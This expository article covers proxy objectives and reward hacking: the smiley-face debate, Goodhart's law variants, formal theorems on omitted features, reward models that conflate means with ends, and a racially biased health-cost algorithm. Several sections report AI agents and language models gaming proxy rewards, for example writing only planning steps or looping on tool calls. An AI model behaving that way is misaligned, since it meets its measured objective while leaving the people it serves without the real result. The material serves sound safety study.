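# Proxy objectives that are met while the intended value goes unserved

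## A formal measure in place of a value

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers tell a system to maximise in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. A school, for example, wants its pupils to learn and rewards exam marks. The makers of an AI system may want it to promote health, fairness or happiness, but a computer needs a number it can calculate, so they choose one that has risen and fallen with the value in the past, and often name it after the value. Once the system becomes good at raising the number, it may do so in ways that leave the value unchanged or damage it, while every score the designers look at improves. AI safety researchers discuss this problem under several names, including reward hacking, specification gaming and Goodhart's law.

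### Happiness measured by smiles

An early argument over the problem began with a column in a computer graphics magazine, Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), which asked how to make machines safe when they are far more intelligent than people. Hibbard rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour led to it.

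Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average human happiness as a single number might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, because this would raise the average. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) omits that warning and, citing a book Hibbard published in 2002, describes his plan simply as a program to maximise human happiness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be catastrophic if it worked. In a May 2003 mailing-list exchange, preserved in Hibbard's post *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy the measure, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work until it had the physical means to make them. By 2006 he was using smiley faces as his example, asking in a draft book chapter whether a network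 that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also class a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough AI that used this network for its values might tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny pictures would not fool it. He put the point more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), accusing Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a person.

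The charge is weaker than it sounds, because a machine that can tell two things apart may still give them the same score. It could know everything about the difference between a person and a molecular picture and still have values that count both as smiles. Yudkowsky (2006), in his answer to *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that the AI is the code, so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if it does the wrong thing. The outcome looks foolish only by comparison with what the programmers intended.

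*Magical Categories* (2008) sets out the argument about learning. Suppose the training pictures consist of three smiles, which the programmers label positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they label negative. The machine is later shown a molecular smiley face. A rule that classifies it as a smile and a rule that classifies it as a non-smile can both fit every label the programmers gave. Which rule the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the learning method's built-in preferences among hypotheses. More training pictures rule out some of the possible rules but cannot narrow them to one. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2 to the power 65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.

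Hibbard reasonably replied that even simple networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human ones. Once somebody has thought of molecular faces, engineers can add pictures of them to the negative examples. But Yudkowsky was worried about cases nobody has thought of, especially outcomes that no one has photographed because no one can yet produce them.

His better argument does not depend on a faulty classifier. Suppose the detector agreed with Hibbard about every human facial expression. A weak AI could then obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so it would look like a success. A powerful one could remove a face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. Smiles are evidence of happiness only while happiness produces them, and a sufficiently capable machine could produce them in other ways.

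Hibbard had meanwhile revised the plan. In a 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness so defined would reinforce its behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem to the expressions of agreement, since the machine could manufacture things that resembled people agreeing. Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) he conceded a different fault, which he said made that argument moot. An AI that valued people's "long-term life satisfaction", he wrote, would modify the people so that it could satisfy them more easily. The two faults look closely related, because in both the machine finds an easier way to raise the measure than the one its designers had in mind.

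### The name on the variable

Some of the plan's appeal came from the word "happiness", which made the program sound safe. The program maximises the output of a face, voice and posture classifier, and described that way, it sounds like something one would want to check first.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this habit in 1976, before anyone applied it to machine values. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his attack on "wishful mnemonics", labels such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, then see whether he could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

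Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. Researchers had named a well-known benchmark the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when programs outscored people on it, headlines announced that machines had beaten humans at understanding language. The programs had scored well on a narrow set of tasks, some of which they could solve through statistical shortcuts. An objective carries a larger risk than a benchmark because a system acts on it. Yudkowsky may have made this connection himself, since his *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) cites both McDermott and Hibbard.

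McDermott's test applies directly to Hibbard's plan. If "happiness" is renamed G0034, the machine maximises G0034, a number that a classifier computes from faces, voices and gestures. Anyone who claims that this is good for people then has to argue for it, and the argument has to cover everything the machine might do to raise G0034.

### Meeting the objective without serving the value

The *intended value* is what the designers want the system to serve, here human happiness. In formal models it is the *true utility*, U. The *objective* is the formal quantity the system has to maximise, and the *proxy*, P, is the measure the designers put into the objective in place of the intended value. An *optimiser* is any process that looks for outcomes or behaviour scoring high on an objective, such as training, search or planning. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The *reference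 policy* is the ordinary behaviour from which optimisation starts, and *optimisation pressure* is how far the optimiser moves from the reference policy towards the highest scores.

For any outcome x, the *proxy gap* is P(x) − U(x), with both on a common scale: how much better the outcome scores than it deserves. (Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract in the opposite order, so their gap is negative where this one is positive.)

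Let x₀ be the outcome of the reference policy, and x₁ the outcome with the highest proxy score the optimiser can reach. At x₁ the objective is fully met, and more intelligence or effort would not meet it better. The value goes unserved if U(x₁) is no higher than U(x₀). If P is higher at x₁ than at x₀ but U is lower, the result is a *proxy failure*. Where a policy has several possible outcomes, expected values replace P and U.

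An imperfect proxy does not by itself meet the definition. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Nearly every practical measure does this for some outcomes, often harmlessly, because the optimiser never reaches the outcomes where the rankings differ.

The definition excludes two related problems. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the signal that reports its score, for instance by overwriting the stored number. The problem defined here can occur even when the measurement is accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, training produces a system that pursues a goal other than the one its designers specified, whereas here the system pursues exactly what they specified.

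A record of high-scoring outcomes being good is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise, though designers usually defend proxies this way. Suppose that the proxy score P and the true utility U are equal in all ordinary outcomes and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Add one strange outcome, with P at 100 and U at −100, that ordinary behaviour produces one time in a million. The correlation between P and U across ordinary behaviour is still about 0.98. A designer who collects ten thousand past cases has a 99% chance of never seeing the strange outcome, and will then measure a correlation of exactly 1. But an optimiser that maximises P and can reach the strange outcome at will chooses it every time.

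A correlation describes what happens on average, but maximisation selects a single case, generally a very rare one. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in the training of language models. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the measure, where superficial features come to dominate the score. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) pointed out that the smiling-faces machine makes existing people smile while it is weak, so the early results appear to confirm the method.

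Testing on fresh data helps only if the data come from the conditions the system will later face. Yudkowsky liked to illustrate this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified another 100 that they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story may well be false. Yudkowsky admits in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that he could find no first-hand report of it, though he maintains that failures of this type are a real concern in building networks. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a commentary published with that chapter, found the story unenlightening and complained that warnings at this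 level give engineers no practical advice. That seems a fair criticism of the chapter, but the logical point still holds, because the held-back photographs had the same flaw as the training set and so could not reveal it.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

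As it stands the law gives no mechanism. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant supplied four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Applied to smiles, they come out as follows:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. The person with the widest smile in a room is probably happy, and probably also has a wide mouth.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. More smiling goes with more happiness among people, and tells us nothing about a galaxy of molecular faces.
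- **Causal.** The proxy and the value occur together, but the proxy does not bring about the value, so forcing the proxy up achieves nothing. Wires that pull up the corners of a mouth cheer nobody.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents, with aims of their own, learn what the measure is and supply it. A shop pays its staff a bonus for smiling, and they smile whatever their mood.

A single case can involve more than one of these failures. Yudkowsky's wired face is a causal failure, and the mass production of such faces is both causal and extremal.

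The regressional variant is the only one that needs nothing beyond chance, and its size is easy to calculate. Let the proxy be the value plus noise, P = U + E, where U and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If an outcome scores P = 4, the expected value of U is 2, because U and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts for half the score on average. The general formula gives the same result. The best prediction of U is the covariance of U and P, divided by the variance of P, times the score, which is 1/2 × 4 = 2. The expected proxy gap is also 2, and it grows in proportion to the score.

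The same model shows how much value is lost by choosing by proxy. Among 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest P will have a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, on average. Someone who could see U directly would pick a candidate worth about 3.2.

The winner's value is therefore lower than its proxy score suggests, but still far above the typical candidate's value of 0. In this model, each further point of proxy adds half a point of value, however hard the optimiser pushes. This depends on the noise being normal. Noise with more frequent extreme values can remove the gain altogether, so the formal conditions for a safe proxy have to account for it. Even then, independent noise only wastes the optimiser's effort. Value falls as the proxy rises only if the means of raising the proxy does damage that the proxy leaves out.

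## Goods left out of the objective, and means treated as ends

Raising a measure usually requires money, time or attention, which an optimiser can take from anything the measure leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a model of this that is simple enough to allow proofs.

### A shared budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* people care about, such as how much happiness or beauty there is. True utility U rises with every feature. The proxy P depends on only some of them and rises with each of those. An *unmentioned feature* is one that P does not depend on.

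Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any feature uses more resources, and that the optimiser can reach only states whose total resource use is within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. Utility, the proxy P and resource use are all continuous, so a very small change in a feature changes them only very slightly. The optimiser moves through the states within the limit until P is as high as it can go, and they assume nothing about the route it takes.

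One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility U is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and well-being.

Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below 0. True utility, the sum of all four, is then 16. If the optimiser shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is 10 at that point and can still rise. It peaks at 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. Utility is then also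 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, utility ended below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The collapse of diversity and well-being did not depend on the specific numbers. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives the proof. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state with the highest achievable proxy score, where the proxy includes happiness but not beauty, and beauty is still above its minimum.

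1. Reduce beauty slightly, keeping it above its lower bound. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on beauty.
2. The cost has now fallen, because cost rises with every feature. This leaves a little room under the limit.
3. Use the room to increase happiness slightly. Because cost is continuous, a small enough increase stays within the limit.
4. The proxy score has gone up, because it rises with happiness.

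So the state the optimiser reached did not have the highest score, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument applies to any other feature the proxy omits, so they are all at their lower bounds when the proxy is at its maximum.

The proof doesn't assume that the optimiser is malicious or makes errors. It also doesn't use true utility, so it covers proxies that nobody values for their own sake. For example, people may care only about x but maximise y because the two were correlated in the past. The optimiser then drives x to its minimum. Neth offers this as an explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

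The argument depends on the second step, though. If keeping an unmentioned feature uses nothing that the optimiser could use elsewhere, reducing it frees no resources and the argument fails. The theorem therefore applies to goods that compete for the same resources. This includes a great deal, since nearly everything people value takes time, space or energy, but someone has to check in each case that the goods do compete.

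### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving a feature the objective omits to its minimum is not always a disaster. Whether people end up worse off depends on what they lost, what they gained in exchange and where they started.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the cost limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best affordable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. An optimiser that starts from (3, 3) might go through these states:

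| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness can rise at first without reducing beauty, because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units available. After that, any further gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the trade-off worsens until the last 0.08 of happiness takes away a whole unit of beauty. Overall, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.

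If the optimiser starts from (2, 2) instead, it ends in the same state, with all the beauty gone, but this time utility rises from 4 to about 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is called *Compactness*. For any level of utility u, consider all the states that are within the cost limit and worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if, for every u, this set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This means that changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually puts it over the cost limit or makes it worse than u. This tends to happen when each extra unit of a good adds more to the cost than the last, or less to utility.

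They prove that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of unlimited harm. This means that, for any level of utility, maximising a proxy that omits a feature will eventually bring utility down to that level or below, provided the feature's lower bound is low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, utility would end at about −5.7.

Compactness fails, for example, when the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimiser gives up allows one more unit of y, which contributes twice as much utility. This exchange raises utility however low x falls, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility.

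One of Neth's two objections to Compactness as an account of proxy failure is that its guarantee depends on lower bounds, which may not be low enough. In his example, Compactness holds, yet people who start from (2, 2) end up better off because beauty cannot fall below 0.

Compactness also excludes any utility function with a floor. If utility can't fall below 0, then every state within the cost limit is worth at least 0, and without lower bounds on the variables, the set of such states is unbounded. But a floor does not prevent proxy failure. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This doesn't change how the states are ranked, so the optimiser acts the same as before, and from (3, 3) utility still falls.

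The objection about floors seems less damaging to the theorem itself, because the theorem is about when harm has no limit, and a floor limits it. But Neth is right that Compactness cannot be the general explanation of proxy failure, since a proxy can fail just by leaving people worse off than they started.

### Minimal and Actual Balance

One of the two conditions Neth proposes, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so it cannot lead to any of these best states. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would leave something for at least one of the parties absent from the negotiations.

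Minimal Balance guarantees only that people miss an opportunity, not that they end up worse off. It holds in the example above even for people who start from (2, 2) and gain. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) has a result of similar strength for language models. If the true reward is the training reward plus a missing term, a model that maximises the training reward can fall short of the best true reward.

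*Actual Balance* is stronger. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Since maximising the proxy leads to one of those states, Actual Balance guarantees a proxy failure. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for people who start from (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails for people who start from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

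Both conditions also assume less about "true utility" than Compactness, which needs a numerical scale. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, and Minimal Balance only that they can pick out the best ones.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the feature would leave people worse off than they are now. It is still useful because it turns a general worry about proxies into a specific claim that people can dispute case by case. Neth imagines a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. They can publish more by making each paper a little less significant, which may even benefit research. Actual Balance holds if no number of papers with the least possible significance would be better than what the department produces now. That seems plausible for research.

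Neth also measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is the most utility it would be worth giving up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 for people who start from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for people who start from (2, 2). The ideal loss is positive under Minimal Balance, and the actual loss is positive under Actual Balance. Both definitions assume that only one state maximises the proxy.

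All of these results describe only where the optimiser ends up in the long run, not how quickly it gets there or what happens on the way. In the table above, utility rose before it fell, which is why changing the proxy over time or stopping early might help.

The results also apply only to proxies that leave out a feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every feature people care about but can weight them wrongly.

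### Rewarding a step on the way

A natural response to an omission is to add to the objective. Designers often reward the steps that lead to a goal as well as the goal itself, because an agent learns slowly from a rare final reward alone. Such an objective may leave nothing out and still fail because it rewards means as if they were ends, a problem that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

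In one example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if it mistakes her means for her end, it will cook more vegetables.

In the formal version, an agent moves between states one step at a time. Each state s has a reward r(s) for how good it is in itself, and the true utility of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, also gives each state a *value*, V(s), a technical term unrelated to the intended value of a design. V(s) is the total future reward, above the long-run average, that the agent can expect if it starts from s and acts as well as possible. For example, a dentist's waiting room has a low reward but a high V, because being there leads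 to healthier teeth.

A proxy reward p *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and zero point,

p(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent receives V as if it were reward.

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward, M. The agent has to pass through the instrumental state to reach the goal. At each step that it tries to leave the common state, it has a small probability ε of moving to the instrumental state. There it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state.

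With M = 100 and ε = 1/98, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns an average of 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

If V is set to 0 in the common state, it is about 99 at the goal and 97 in the instrumental state, because the goal is only one step away. If the proxy gives V 3% of the weight, the instrumental state scores 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9. An agent that stays there gets 1.9 per step, whereas the full circuit averages only about 1.0. The proxy still gives nearly 100 for reaching the goal, but the agent can get that only once every hundred steps. So an agent that maximises the proxy stays one step short of the goal permanently, at a true reward of −1 per step.

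Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any degree of conflation leads to the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε small enough. But for any particular M and ε, there is a degree of conflation too small to matter, which is about 2% for the numbers above. Their proof, in an extended version of the paper, requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which at 3% conflation means an M above 10,000. The failure already occurs at an M of 100, so these bounds are stricter than necessary.

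The environment is vulnerable because the agent cannot return to the goal often, but can stay indefinitely in a state that is good only as a means of reaching the goal.

### How people's choices teach the wrong reward

Designers can create this mixture by hand, but they can also learn it from people without noticing. They often train a *reward model* to predict human judgements, then use its score as the objective. People compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The standard fitting method assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the larger total. But people also care about where a clip is heading, so Marklund and colleagues suppose that they also add the V of its final state.

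When two clips each show a single step from the same state, the reward at the start is the same for both and cancels out, so people's preference depends only on the V of the two end states. The fitting method attributes that whole preference to reward. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The method then completely conflates reward with V, and collecting more of the same data will not correct this.

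In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward stops in the instrumental state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is just above 1 when ε is small. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and V instead.

Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for real settings, and their theorem on slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. But they point to similar behaviour in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Instead, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could earn the reward for completion only once but could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

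They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons between transcripts of professional therapy. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, and later for longer. If the reward model gives credit for the one-minute success, the AI can keep getting credit by asking for more one-minute successes, which it could no longer do if the patient were cured.

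Progress can be rewarded without causing this problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses it when it moves to a less promising one, so it gains nothing overall by circling or staying put. In an experiment published in 1998 that lacked this safeguard, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride around the goal without ever arriving.

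### Language models that never finish

Developers of language models face the same choice between an *outcome reward*, which scores the finished work, and a *process reward*, which scores each step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward to train models to solve mathematics problems. The usual objective adds up the scores for all the steps. Steps about how to approach a problem scored well, while steps that attempted a solution could contain errors and score badly. The model learned to write only the thinking steps and not to solve the problem.

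Cheng and colleagues scored each response by its worst step rather than by the sum of its step scores, so adding more good steps no longer raised the score. Their models performed about as well as models rewarded for correct final answers, with 30% as many training steps.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to write critiques and began repeating the same one. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

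The most detailed measurements come from Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), who trained a small language model to edit film trailers in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. One AI judge scored each turn of the model's work. An outcome score, based partly on a different AI judge, measured the quality of the result.

| Training | Average outcome score | Runs cut off by a budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
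| None | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome reward plus constant process reward | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome reward plus process reward that fades to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a constant process reward, the process score kept rising after the thirtieth of 50 training updates, while the outcome score fell. The model averaged 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 with the outcome reward alone, and often ran out of budget while still gathering evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it overused behaviour that had helped earlier in training, such as inspecting the footage. This fits the three-state example well, since a model can inspect footage repeatedly but can hand in the finished edit only once.

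With a constant process reward, the model still scored higher overall than before training, so the reward was not a proxy failure overall. On one of the four tasks, choosing which shots to use, the score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482. On the longest task, which covered sound and transitions, the model scored 0.239, compared with 0.201 when trained on the outcome reward alone, so rewarding the steps taught it something useful there. The score on that task rose to 0.293 when Zhao and colleagues phased out the process reward between updates 20 and 30.

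## Health need measured by the cost of care

The film-editing model raised its score by changing its own behaviour. An algorithm that only ranks people, and cannot affect the measure it ranks them by, can also miss the intended value. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Outsiders rarely see how such products work, but the researchers had this one's inputs, predictions and objective.

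### How the algorithm chose patients

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was the algorithm's *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict, and a proxy for the health need that the programme was meant to serve. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th.

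The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's risk score with the costs that followed, taken from insurance claims, and with the patient's health, measured by diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone who tested it against its own objective would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

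Black patients were, however, less healthy than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse anaemia and kidney function, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research associates with 30% higher mortality.

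The algorithm selected too few Black patients for their level of illness, even though they were overrepresented among those selected. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. They were also much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions on average against 1.2 for white patients, so their share should have been higher still. To estimate how much higher, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The much-quoted 46.5% is a benchmark, not the result of a new algorithm, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

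### Two causes of cost

The cost of a patient's care depends on both need and access. Sicker people tend to receive more treatment, but people run up medical bills only if they get treated. Race is connected to access through poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors, among other things. Claims data do not record access, so an algorithm cannot use low costs to distinguish a healthy patient from one who has trouble getting care. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus use this case to argue that modellers should state what they assume about such unobserved causes.

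Suppose each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of treatment a year for people with good access to care and $7,500 for people with poor access. Treatment then costs $30,000 a year both for someone with three conditions and good access and for someone with four conditions and poor access. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 after adjusting for specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare and how doctors treat Black patients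 may be obstacles to care. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Access to care differs between groups, unlike the independent noise in the earlier model. It is lower on average for Black patients, so cost consistently understates their need relative to that of white patients. Collecting more data would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this distortion.

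More accurate cost predictions would not have closed the gap either, because the gap is between cost and need. They could even widen it. Suppose a developer adds the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic as an input. If people who live far away get less treatment, the new input makes the cost predictions more accurate by lowering the scores of distant patients who are just as sick as everyone else. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health care case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients an algorithm identifies when its label is biased.

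One of the study's simulations gives an idea of what harder optimisation would do. The patients who enrolled in the programme accounted for 2.9% of all costs and 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, and 19.2% of them were Black. Filling the same number of places with the patients predicted to cost the most would raise the share of costs to 10.0%, but the share of chronic conditions only to 4.7%. The proportion of Black patients would fall to 17.2%.

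The same problem arises whenever a measure also depends on something else that differs between groups. Recorded crime, for example, rises with actual crime and also with how closely the police watch a neighbourhood.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table covers only patients whose data the researchers did not use in training, and shows what the 3% ranked highest by each model accounted for.

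| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the measure of health need from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients' share of illness rose by about two-fifths, while their share of total costs fell and their share of avoidable costs stayed almost the same.

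Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about its budget would therefore have had reason to prefer the avoidable-cost label. This weakens the best defence of the original label, which is that the programme existed partly to save money. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

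The table also shows that ranking patients by predicted cost served need better than choosing them at random. The top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, three and a half times the share expected from random selection. By the definition used so far, this was therefore not a proxy failure for patients as a whole. The loss was the gap between this selection and the best achievable one, Neth's ideal proxy loss, and it fell disproportionately on Black patients.

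Doctors did little to make up for it. If they had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% of the patients in the programme would have been Black, compared with the actual 19.2%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The hospital already had better labels for health need than cost. It held diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which record the chronic conditions the programme was meant to manage. Unlike Hibbard's machine, which could manufacture smiles, the algorithm could only sort patients and had no way to change the label, so a measure that tracked need reasonably well among existing patients was good enough.

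A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect measure of health need, because a doctor has to diagnose them, and diagnosis also depends on access to care. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the count understates their illness, and the real gap is larger than the one the study measured.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, using one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Part of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions. A measure not used in the label, such as blood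 pressure, would have been a stricter test. Still, the result shows that most of the measured disparity came from the choice of label, and that the manufacturer could remove it without a new statistical method.

### Later work on label choice

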